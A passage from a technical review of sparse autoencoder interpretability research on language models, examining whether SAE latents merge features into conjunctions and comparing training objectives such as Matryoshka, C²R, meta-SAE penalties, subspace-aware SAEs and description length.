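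Another check used the value that the encoder computes for a latent before applying the threshold. A strongly negative value would suggest something in the activation opposes the latent, and a value near zero would suggest the latent's direction is absent. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier had values near zero on the noun. In Mistral, almost all the values were negative, and GPT-2 showed no clear pattern.

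But values near zero can't distinguish between the explanations that matter most here: a conjunctive code, absorption, and a feature the model has stopped representing. In the three-latent code described earlier, the latent for "feature 1 alone" computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, so when both features are present at full strength, its value before the ReLU is $1 - 1 = 0$. In the toy model, a general latent suppressed by absorption also ends up at exactly zero, as does a perfectly factorised latent whose feature the model has stopped representing.

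Interference between latents could also cause losses, because decoder directions overlap and adding one can reduce the projection onto another. To test this, Bolik and colleagues added random mixtures of up to 2,000 decoder directions to the noun's activation, with each mixture scaled to the activation's length. In some layers of the Gemma models, mixtures with positive weights switched off about as many latents as real adjectives did. But those losses were concentrated in the early and middle layers, whereas the losses from real adjectives grew with depth. Interference probably contributes, although a random mixture of that size only crudely approximates the effect of adding a real adjective such as "yellow".

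Bolik and colleagues also doubt that feature absorption is the main cause. The Gemma SAEs used a Matryoshka loss, which is meant to reduce absorption, but they lost latents at about the same rate as the others. This comparison is weaker than it looks because each model came with only one type of SAE. A fair test would compare Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs trained on the same model.

The adjective experiment shows that a noun's active latents depend heavily on the words before it, but not whether this dependence begins in the SAE or in the model. Training a linear probe to recognise shovels from the activations of bare nouns, then testing it on shovels described by adjectives, would have settled much of this. If the probe kept working while the latents switched off, the change would come from the SAE.

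### Do a robin and a penguin share latents?

Bolik and colleagues did include dense activations in another experiment, which kept the category fixed and changed the member. They took words from classic psychology studies of categories such as birds, and measured how similar each pair of words was. For the SAEs, similarity meant the overlap between the two sets of active latents. For the activations, it meant cosine similarity. They then grouped the words by similarity and compared the groups with the human categories, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The best scores across layers for the Gemma models, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents, were:

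| Gemma 3 model | Activations | SAE with L0 of 60–150 | SAE with L0 of 10–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 1B | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 4B | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 12B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

In the three larger models, the less sparse SAE grouped the words slightly better than the activations did. The SAEs did clearly worse for GPT-2 (0.22 against 0.30 for the activations) and Llama (0.30 against 0.43). So SAEs do not always lose the category.

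The effect of sparsity is more consistent. In every Gemma model, the sparser SAE scored lower than the denser one of the same width, and the same was true of SAEs with 262,000 latents. This would be expected if sparsity pressure replaced a general "bird" latent with latents for particular birds. But the overlap between two sets of 15 latents is also noisier than the overlap between two sets of 100, which could lower the score even if the latents were equally general.

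### Combinations left out of training

The experiments above use words whose combinations may well have appeared in the SAE's training data. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) deliberately withheld some combinations from training. Their synthetic data had between 50 and 10,000 features, usually with ten present in each input, compressed into fewer dimensions than features. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half during the test. The second-half features also appeared in training, but never with feature 1. The task was to decide whether the strength of feature 1 was above 0.5.

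Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained linear probes directly on the activations, and superposition can make these fail too. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad w_3 = \big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

The training data contain features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. Let $(a, b)$ be the activation and $f_1, f_2, f_3$ the strengths of the features. A probe can compute $a + b/\sqrt3$, which gives

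| Features present | Value of $a + b/\sqrt3$ |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | $f_1$ |
| 2 and 3 (training) | $-f_3$ |
| 1 and 3 (held out) | $f_1 - f_3$ |

On the training data, this value is above 0.5 exactly when $f_1$ is, so the probe is perfect. On the held-out pair, the value is $f_1$ minus the strength of feature 3. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the inputs on which $f_1$ is above 0.5.

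An SAE latent can fail in the same way. A latent that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b/\sqrt3)$ matches feature 1 exactly throughout training but gives the wrong value on the new pair. The formula that works for all three pairs is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + |b|/\sqrt3)$, which a one-layer encoder can't compute because of the absolute value. The latent fails because its encoder fits the combinations that occurred in training. It isn't conjunctive, since it would fire on feature 1 alone.

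Sparse coding searches for a code for each activation separately, rather than using a fixed encoder. It looks for the code with the lowest sum of reconstruction error and L1 penalty, usually by taking a small step to reduce the error, shrinking every latent towards zero, and repeating this a hundred times or more. In the example, with non-negative activations and a small penalty, the search finds the right pair of features every time. Any other exact code adds the same amount to all three latents, which cancels in the reconstruction but raises the penalty. An SAE's encoder replaces the search with a single quick calculation learned from the training data. The amortisation gap is the resulting loss of accuracy compared with searching separately for each input.

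In the full experiment, sparse coding with the true feature directions was about 97% accurate on the held-out combinations, however many features there were, so the activations contained enough information to solve the task. When sparse coding also had to learn the directions, it reached about 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With many more features, it did worse than the probe because it no longer found the right directions. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

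More training data didn't bring the SAEs close to sparse coding. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 100 to 100,000 in a setting with 100 features. They matched each feature to a latent and averaged the correlations. For sparse coding, the average rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 examples. For the ReLU and TopK SAEs, it levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, and for the JumpReLU SAE it fell.

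### Wrong directions or a weak encoder?

To test whether the encoder alone caused the failure, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's decoder directions and replaced its encoder with sparse coding. In most cases this barely helped, and the correlation with the true features stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. Sparse coding that learned its own directions scored between 0.75 and 0.95. They therefore attribute the failure to the SAE's directions, because no method of choosing latents can recover features whose directions are wrong. The encoder may still contribute, since an SAE learns its encoder and directions together, and poor codes during training can lead to poor directions.

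The TopK SAE was an exception. With 100 features, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and sparse coding with those directions scored about 0.87 on held-out combinations. But only about half of the latents its own encoder activated were correct, so the encoder seems to have been the weaker part. The advantage disappeared with 5,000 features, where neither the SAEs nor sparse coding found the right directions.

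These failures aren't good evidence for conjunctive latents. A conjunctive code uses fewer active latents than there are features on the input, but the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more. When ten of the 100 features were present, they activated about 90% of their latents. Barin-Pacela and colleagues had trained these SAEs with a sparsity penalty of 0.0001, a thousandth of the weight they used for sparse coding, so the SAEs were under very little pressure to be sparse.

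The small training sets may also explain some of the contrast with the union test. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 5,000 examples in most experiments and never more than 100,000, while Bolik and colleagues trained on 15 to 50 million. The tests also differ in that only Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the latents with the true features.

They also tried sparse coding on two real models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, using eight text classification tasks, such as identifying a news article's topic or a person's occupation. The table shows the average accuracy of a classifier trained on each representation.

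| Model | Activations | SAE latents | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, sparse coding beat the TopK SAE on all eight tasks and the activations on six, though its margins over the activations were tiny. More importantly, the training and test texts came from the same datasets, so the experiment did not hold out any combination of properties. Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge this and note that no public benchmark holds out combinations for natural language. A classifier that can use every latent would also succeed on a conjunctive code, as Olah's example of adding up the units for red shapes showed. The results therefore indicate that the SAEs kept most of the information needed for the tasks, but they don't show how the SAEs divided it among latents.

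### One concept in five kinds of question

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, came closer to holding out a condition in a real model. They studied answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered from the information available, and changed the kind of question. They chose latents using SQuAD, a dataset of short passages with questions about them, and then tested those latents on four other datasets:

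- IDK has questions in the same style about other short passages.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- Equation asks for a calculation such as n / v, where the prompt may or may not give both values.
- Celebrity asks for the age of a person, who is either a famous actor or someone with an invented name.

The SAEs came from the Gemma Scope collection for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and had about 131,000 latents. On SQuAD, the best single latent at layer 31 was about 80% accurate, compared with about 90% for a linear probe on the activations. Results on the other datasets were inconsistent. Several latents and the probe did well on Equation, and a few latents matched the probe on IDK. A few latents did reasonably well on Celebrity, where the probe did badly, but the latents did poorly on BoolQ.

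When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset directly, they found a latent that was more than 80% accurate on it, but these weren't the latents they had found by searching on SQuAD. Combining up to five latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on the other datasets. Rewording the SQuAD prompt made little difference, so sensitivity to phrasing alone doesn't explain the failures.

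The model may not have one general answerability feature for the SAE to find. Heindrich and colleagues trained ten linear probes on activations from different samples of SQuAD. The probes pointed in similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied strongly. This unreliable transfer makes it doubtful that the SAE has split a general feature into one latent for passages, another for equations and so on. Noticing that an equation lacks a variable and not recognising a name could easily be separate properties.

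Results also became considerably worse when Heindrich and colleagues chose latents and trained probes on BoolQ instead of SQuAD. Each unanswerable example in BoolQ pairs a question with the passage from a similar example, so the dataset covers only one way for a question to be unanswerable. Training on several datasets and holding out one would make it harder for either method to rely on the quirks of a single dataset.

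The main results also use each latent's value before its activation function, because many latents were inactive after it. Before the activation function, a latent is just a linear direction in the activations, much like a probe, so the experiment mostly tests whether the encoder's directions generalise. Only the additional results use the value after the activation function and so test whether the latents activate on the right inputs. Those results were similar, though fewer latents were useful.

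Heindrich and colleagues also review two earlier comparisons that changed the language of the text. In one, classifiers that used SAE latents to detect bioweapons content generalised well to other languages in some settings, but a mismatch in text format could make them perform worse. In the other, neither SAE latents nor activations performed clearly better.

### The same sentence in two alphabets

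Changing the language usually changes the words, the grammar and often the alphabet at once. Serbian allows a cleaner test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a simple rule converts one into the other, so the tokens change while the sentence stays the same. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the latents active on the final token, using 30 Serbian sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. It tested five Gemma 3 models, with SAEs of about 65,000 latents.

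The overlap, measured by Jaccard similarity, averaged 0.58 for the same sentence in the two alphabets and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. It was still 0.47 when both the alphabet and the wording changed. From the smallest model to the largest, the overlap rose from 0.50 to 0.65 for the same sentence and fell from about 0.42 to 0.21 for unrelated sentences.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) repeated the comparison with 300 sentences from news, travel and educational texts, each in Serbian, English and Russian. The SAEs had 16,384 latents and a low L0, between 10 and 20. The table gives averages over all 62 layers of the largest Gemma 3 model. The last column gives the approximate share of active latents that the two texts have in common, calculated from the Jaccard similarity $J$ as $2J/(1+J)$, assuming that both texts activate equally many latents.

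| What changes | Jaccard similarity | Share of latents in common |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet only (Serbian) | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording only (English) | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language only (Serbian to Russian, both Cyrillic) | 0.50 | 67% |
| Language, alphabet and wording (English to Russian) | 0.39 | 56% |
| Everything, including the meaning | 0.13 | 23% |

For an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, the overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. If the dictionary had separate latents for each combination of meaning and language, these pairs would have overlapped no more than unrelated sentences. So even in very sparse SAEs, much of the representation of a sentence's content does not depend on its language or alphabet.

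Rewording an English sentence without changing its meaning replaced about 23% of the active latents, so some of the 20% to 60% lost in the adjective test may be an ordinary response to different wording. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tokens and mostly different SAEs.

Other studies have mixed results. Karne cites one that found SAE latents for grammatical concepts shared across very different languages. Another found that text activates largely different latents when it is written in Latin letters instead of the language's usual script. Karne suggests this may be because models rarely see such text, whereas both Serbian alphabets are in everyday use.

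### When a label fits only one language

Individual latents can fail even when the average overlap is high. Researchers usually rely on a short description of each latent, which another language model writes from the texts that activate the latent most strongly. A description such as "violent content" implies that the latent responds to violence in any language.

To test such labels, Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and kept those whose labels described content. These latents should be among the most general, since English and Russian differ in alphabet, grammar and vocabulary. Karne then checked whether they also fired on the same sentence in Serbian. They failed to fire on the Serbian sentence up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. The gap was larger in later layers, and nothing in the labels indicated it.

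The factor of four probably overstates the problem. Karne selected latents that had fired on the English original, so they were especially likely to fire on its paraphrase. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this bias, because neither was used to select the latents. The latents failed to fire on Cyrillic sentences up to 1.35 times as often as on the same sentences in Latin script.

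Neither Serbian study reports a probe on the activations, so the cause of these misses is uncertain. They were more common in the languages and scripts that the model had probably seen less often, and the model may represent meaning less clearly there. The SAE could also produce this pattern if most of its training text were in English, because a latent that combined a concept with English would lower the sparsity penalty on most inputs that contain the concept. A probe trained on English and Russian activations and tested on Serbian would help to separate these explanations. If the probe recognised the concept equally well in both alphabets while the latent missed more Cyrillic sentences, the SAE would be the cause.

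## Can a different training objective yield more factorised latents?

If the training loss causes SAEs to merge features, changing the loss should change how much they merge. Researchers have tried several changes, mostly to get more useful latents, but the results are also evidence about what causes merging. The most informative comparisons keep width and L0 fixed, so that only the incentive to merge differs.

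### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once, each made up of the first $m$ latents. Every dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without the latents that come later:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2 .$$

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with five nested dictionaries, ranging from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. A BatchTopK cap limits the number of active latents, and an additional loss term revives latents that have stopped firing.

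This protects general latents from absorption. For example, suppose "dog" is in the smallest dictionary and "labrador" is only in the largest, with perpendicular feature directions of length 1. All five reconstructions use the same latent activations, so if absorption stops "dog" from firing on a labrador, it is silent in all five. The four smaller dictionaries have no "labrador" latent to compensate, so each one's squared error rises from 1 to 2, which adds 4 to the loss.

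At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same width. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. However, it explained 70% of the variance rather than 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

Two variations make it more likely that the nested losses caused the improvement. Giving the full dictionary more weight in the loss brought the model's predictions closer to the original but increased absorption. Using three nested dictionaries instead of five had the same effects, while using ten reduced absorption slightly further but made reconstruction considerably worse. Low L0 therefore doesn't make absorption unavoidable, because the other terms in the loss can outweigh the sparsity pressure.

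Both the first-letter test and the paper's toy model use nested features. For properties that combine freely, the argument is weaker. A small dictionary still benefits from keeping colour and shape apart, because it can reuse separate latents, but small dictionaries are also the most prone to hedging. A dictionary of 2,048 latents has room for many common combinations, and the loss does not discourage them at that size.

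In models trained on chess and Othello, where researchers know which board properties matter, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other types of SAE at matching those properties or reconstructing the board. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested loss doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels. In the adjective test described earlier, Matryoshka SAEs lost latents about as often as the others.

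### Counting activity across a batch

The L1 penalty and the TopK cap both look at one input at a time. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add a term that looks at how each latent behaves across a whole batch. For latent $i$, let $Z_i$ be the list of its activations on the batch, $j(i)$ the latent with the most similar decoder direction, and $\rho_i$ the cosine similarity between the two directions, with negative values set to zero. With $n$ latents, the added loss is proportional to

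$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^2 \big( \lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert_2 \big) .$$

Suppose a batch has 5 labradors and 20 other dogs. The table compares the sum of the two lengths in brackets with the ordinary L1 penalty.

| Code | L1 penalty | Sum of batch lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Separate "dog" and "labrador" latents | 25 + 5 = 30 | √25 + √5 ≈ 7.2 |
| "Labrador" absorbs "dog" | 20 + 5√2 ≈ 27.1 | √20 + √10 ≈ 7.6 |

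The L1 penalty favours absorption, but the batch lengths favour separate latents. The factor $\rho_i^2$ strengthens this effect, because separate latents at right angles incur no penalty, while the absorbing "labrador" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "dog". The loss also discourages some conjunctive latents. "Red triangle" and "red square" share the red direction and have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so both incur this similarity penalty. Seven correct latents for the days of the week could incur it too, if the model stores the days along similar directions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress distinct features of this kind.

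They compared it with BatchTopK, Matryoshka and OrtSAE, which directly penalises similar decoder directions. All the SAEs had 65,536 latents and were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The first three columns below are averages over five training runs at an L0 of 100.

| SAE | Model output preserved (1 is perfect) | Absorption | Average highest cosine | Bias removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.9621 | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.035 |
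| Matryoshka | 0.9597 | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.117 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9615 | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.086 |
| C²R | 0.9628 | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.105 |

C²R cut absorption by about two thirds without visibly worsening reconstruction. Increasing its penalty from 0.1 to 10 steadily lowered absorption from 0.193 to 0.043, and reconstruction worsened only at the highest setting.

The "highest cosine" column gives the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour's, averaged over latents. Researchers use it to measure composition, but OrtSAE and C²R are both trained to avoid similar directions, so their low scores partly reflect their training objectives. One of Jin and colleagues' controls shows that the measure can also be misleading. When they removed the factor $\rho_i^2$, absorption fell to 0.052, but the average highest cosine rose to 0.433, above the BatchTopK baseline,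 and reconstruction became much worse. Overlap between directions and the failure of general latents to fire are evidently separate problems.

The bias-removal test is more relevant to colour and shape. A classifier learns to recognise professions from data in which, for example, every nurse is a woman. Researchers then switch off the latents for gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. If the SAE has a latent for "female nurse", switching it off also removes some information about profession. Matryoshka and C²R both score about three times as high as BatchTopK, which suggests that they separate gender and profession better.

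The RAVEL benchmark tests whether changing latents can alter one attribute of something without altering another, such as a city's country without its language. C²R, however, performed about the same as plain BatchTopK on RAVEL, so its lower absorption and less similar directions did not make these attributes easier to change separately.

### Penalising directions that decompose

Levinson turns the meta-SAE from a diagnostic into part of the training. The two SAEs train together, and the main SAE pays a penalty for each decoder direction that the meta-SAE reconstructs well:

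$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert w_i - \hat{w}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\hat{w}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of direction $w_i$, and $\sigma$ sets how close the reconstruction must be to count towards the penalty. If the meta-SAE has learned directions for "red" and "triangle", a "red triangle" latent is easy to reconstruct and incurs nearly the full penalty. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE, so the meta-SAE keeps adapting to the main SAE.

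The main experiment used layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents. BatchTopK held L0 at 64 with and without the penalty. Levinson also trained the two SAEs together with $\lambda_2$ set to zero. This had no systematic effect, so any improvement comes from the penalty rather than the joint training.

The main measure was the correlation $\varphi$ between the firing of two latents, which is 0 if they fire independently and positive if they fire together more often than chance predicts. At the best setting, the penalty reduced the average absolute value of $\varphi$ over all pairs by 7.5% and raised the squared reconstruction error by 9.3%. The 7.5% fall is relative to a baseline SAE with an average of 0.00227, which puts the penalised SAE at about 0.00210. Four other SAEs trained without the penalty averaged about 0.00215, so compared with them the fall is only about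 2%, unless Levinson measured them differently. The strongest penalty raised the correlation by 3% to 4%, which contradicts the claim that the effect grows steadily with the penalty.

Even a real fall in co-occurrence does not necessarily mean that the code is more factorised, as with the clusters Clarke and colleagues studied. The table compares two separate latents with the earlier three-latent conjunctive code, for two features that are each present on 5% of inputs.

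| How often the second feature accompanies the first | Average absolute $\varphi$, factorised | Average absolute $\varphi$, conjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time (independent) | 0 | 0.02 |
| 50% of the time | 0.47 | 0.03 |

The measure correctly favours the factorised code when features are independent, but strongly favours the conjunctive code when features often occur together. A sparsity penalty also rewards conjunctive latents most when features often occur together, so a dictionary could score better by learning more combinations.

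Levinson's second measure tests how well a description predicts a latent's behaviour. A language model describes the latent, and a judge model uses the description to try to tell a real example from one in which random words have replaced the most relevant ones. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means guessing. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, and 51.6% of matched latents improved. In a less complete test on Gemma 2 9B, the average rose by 8.6%. Levinson notes that a latent can also become easier to describe by becoming narrower, so he looked for latents that had split into several with distinct meanings.

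The examples he found mostly separate different senses of a word. A latent for "cookies" split into one for food and two for web browsers, and a latent for "let" split into latents for suggestions, changes of topic and permission. These are improvements, but the original latents were polysemantic and not conjunctive. One of the new latents may even be less factorised than the one it replaced. The original latent for "too" responded to excess in general, according to its description, while its main successor responds to "too" in contexts of regret or a bad outcome, which sounds like a combination of two properties.

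### Latents with several directions

A circle of weekdays doesn't lie along a single direction, so an ordinary SAE needs several latents to represent it. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove how quickly the number of latents grows and propose an SAE in which each latent is a group of directions.

Their first proof is geometric. Suppose a feature can point anywhere in a space of $d$ dimensions, always with length $t$, and the SAE has to reconstruct it with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ using at most $k$ active latents. If $k$ is less than $d$, the number of latents $N$ must satisfy

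$$N \ge C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. The reason is that any $k$ directions can only reconstruct points close to the flat space they span. On the sphere of possible values, those points form a thin band whose area shrinks in proportion to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. A dictionary of $N$ latents offers at most $kN^k$ such bands, and together they have to cover an area of fixed size, so $N$ has to grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

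For example, with one active latent at a time, reconstructing every point on a circle of radius 1 to within 0.1 takes 16 directions, even if latents can be negative. Getting within 0.01 takes 158. With two active latents that can be negative, two perpendicular directions reconstruct every point perfectly.

Real SAEs have dozens of active latents per input, so the geometry alone doesn't make them fragment a circle. Dalili and Mahdavi's second proof therefore concerns the L1 penalty. Like Dorrell's result on spare latents, it starts from the fact that $d$ perpendicular active latents leave a total error of $\lambda\sqrt{d}$, while a single latent pointing straight at the input leaves only $\lambda$. Turning a spare latent towards the middle of the $d$ directions lowers the loss, so the perpendicular directions can't be the best dictionary if a latent is spare. They argue that repeating this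 step leads to a number of latents proportional to $(t/\lambda)^{d-1}$.

The proof shows that a better dictionary exists and that a continuous path leads to it. It doesn't show that training follows the path, because the spare latent starts inactive and so receives no gradient. Dalili and Mahdavi therefore claim more than their theorem proves when they say that the objective drives trained dictionaries to fragment features.

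The calculation is the same whether the $d$ dimensions belong to one feature or to several. If "red" and "triangle" are both present at varying strengths, the activations also spread over a plane, and extra latents between the two directions reduce the L1 penalty. The penalty therefore does not distinguish between splitting a circular feature into arcs and combining a colour and a shape in one latent.

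The proposed SAE gives each group $k$ its own encoder $E_k$ and decoder $D_k$. Only the $s$ groups with the strongest response stay active, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_{\dim} \sum_k \lVert D_k E_k \rVert_* .$$

The last term sums the singular values of each group's reconstruction map, which discourages unnecessary dimensions within a group. The objective puts no sparsity penalty on activity within an active group. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for data from a single feature, with one active group and a moderate $\lambda_{\dim}$, the best solution puts the whole feature in one group.

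On layer 7 of GPT-2, with the same data and training budget, the mean absorption rate was 0.046, compared with 0.114 for TopK and 0.192 for BatchTopK. Variance explained fell from 99.3% to 98.9%, and the latents were about as easy to describe. Absorption also fell on Mistral 7B, from 24.0% to 18.3%, but the two SAEs also differed in L0 and training budget.

Grouping could still combine separate properties. "Red" and "triangle" use two of the $s$ places if they belong to different groups, but only one if they share a group. A group with six directions could hold three colours and three shapes. Colour would still generalise to new shapes, because activity within a group is linear, but a researcher would find one unit for "coloured shape" with no natural axes inside it. The theorem identifies the solution only up to a rotation within the group. One group of six directions in GPT-2 responds to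 days, months, years and seasons, for which an ordinary SAE used 35 latents in several clusters. Dalili and Mahdavi count this as a success, but it also shows that a group can contain several related features.

### Fewer bits instead of fewer latents

Another option is to replace sparsity as the goal. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE's code as a message and ask how many bits it takes to send. For each active latent, the message has to say which latent it is and how strongly it fires. With $D$ latents and $B$ bits of precision, the length is at most roughly

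$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) .$$

This limits width as well as activity. A GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs about 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits of precision. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly takes 5,376. Using a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens brings L0 down to 1, but naming the latent then takes about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, apparently because they multiplied by the precision where their formula adds it.)

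Ayonrinde and colleagues also apply description length to two features, A and B, that are each either present or absent. Adding a third latent for "A and B" always lowers L0, but it shortens the description only if A and B occur together often enough, because the extra latent also has to be described. They conclude that separate latents give a shorter description when the correlation between A and B is small.

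The correlation needed to favour a conjunctive code depends on how common the features are. If A and B are each present on 5% of inputs, the formula favours the conjunctive code once B accompanies about 13% of the occurrences of A, a correlation of only about 0.08. Minimising description length would therefore remove latents for chance combinations but keep many for properties that are merely associated. For example, if most red things are triangles, a "red triangle" latent makes the code more efficient even if the model doesn't represent that combination as a unit.

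Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths and L0 on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest and widest had latents that looked like whole digits, while the densest had latents for small fragments or dots. The SAE with the shortest description length had latents for pen strokes that could belong to several digits. This is a good example of latents changing from combinations to reusable parts. However, they used description length only to choose between SAEs after training, and digits are much simpler than a language model's activations.

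### How the methods compare

Gains in different rows come from different models and settings, so only the Matryoshka and C²R results in the earlier table are directly comparable.

| Method | Change | Problem it targets | Measured gain | Cost in reconstruction | Tested on held-out combinations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Smaller dictionaries must reconstruct alone | Absorption and splitting | Absorption 0.49 → 0.05 at L0 40 | Variance explained 72% → 70% | No, though bias removal comes close |
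| C²R | Penalty on similar latents across a batch | Absorption and splitting | Absorption 0.191 → 0.066 at L0 100 | None visible | No, though bias removal comes close |
| Decomposability penalty | Penalty on directions a meta-SAE can reconstruct | Latents that blend features | Co-occurrence down 7.5%, description score 0.230 → 0.248 | Squared error up 9.3% | No |
| Subspace-aware SAE | Several directions per latent | Fragmented multi-dimensional features | Absorption 0.114 → 0.046 against TopK | Variance explained 99.3% → 98.9% | Not in the main experiments |
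| Description length | Choose width and L0 by message length | Overly specific latents | Reusable pen strokes | None, since error was held equal | Not in the digit experiment |

The bias-removal test comes close because it breaks an association between two properties, but that association exists only in the classifier's training data. The SAE itself was trained on ordinary text, which contains male nurses as well as female ones.

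### Supplying the concepts or the interactions

A supervised SAE assigns some of its latents to concepts chosen in advance. A simple version adds the term $\mu \sum_c (z_c - y_c)^2$ to the loss, where $y_c$ is 1 if the input has concept $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. With $\lambda = 0.1$, replacing "red" and "triangle" with one latent lowers the original loss on a red triangle by about 0.056, by the earlier arithmetic. The new term adds $2\mu$ if both labelled latents are inactive, so a $\mu$ of 0.03 is enough to prevent the replacement. Once both latents fire, a "red triangle" latent has almost nothing left to reconstruct.

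Labels alone don't solve the problem of generalisation. If every red object in the labelled data is a triangle, the "red" latent can match its labels perfectly by responding to triangles. The labelled examples therefore need to include many combinations of concepts, with some combinations held back for testing. Supervision also can't help with concepts nobody thought to label, which are the ones Peng and colleagues recommend using SAEs to find. Latents without labels are still under the same sparsity pressure.

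Claflin proposes modelling the interactions between features separately from the features themselves. One way to write this is to add a direction $u_{ij}$ for each pair of latents:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\, w_i + \sum_{i<j} z_i z_j\, u_{ij} .$$

The model may add something extra to its activation when "red" and "triangle" occur together. An SAE with a term for each pair of latents can represent this extra part with the pair's term, while the separate "red" and "triangle" latents keep firing. An ordinary SAE needs another latent to represent it. Because 16,384 latents form about 134 million pairs, any practical version has to restrict which pairs interact.

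The sparsity penalty still favours merging features when an SAE has interaction terms, so adding these terms could help identify why a conjunctive latent forms. A researcher could train two SAEs on the same activations, at the same width and L0, with interaction terms in only one. If a "red triangle" latent appears only in the SAE without interaction terms, it probably represents something the model adds for that pair. If it appears in both, the sparsity penalty is the more likely explanation.
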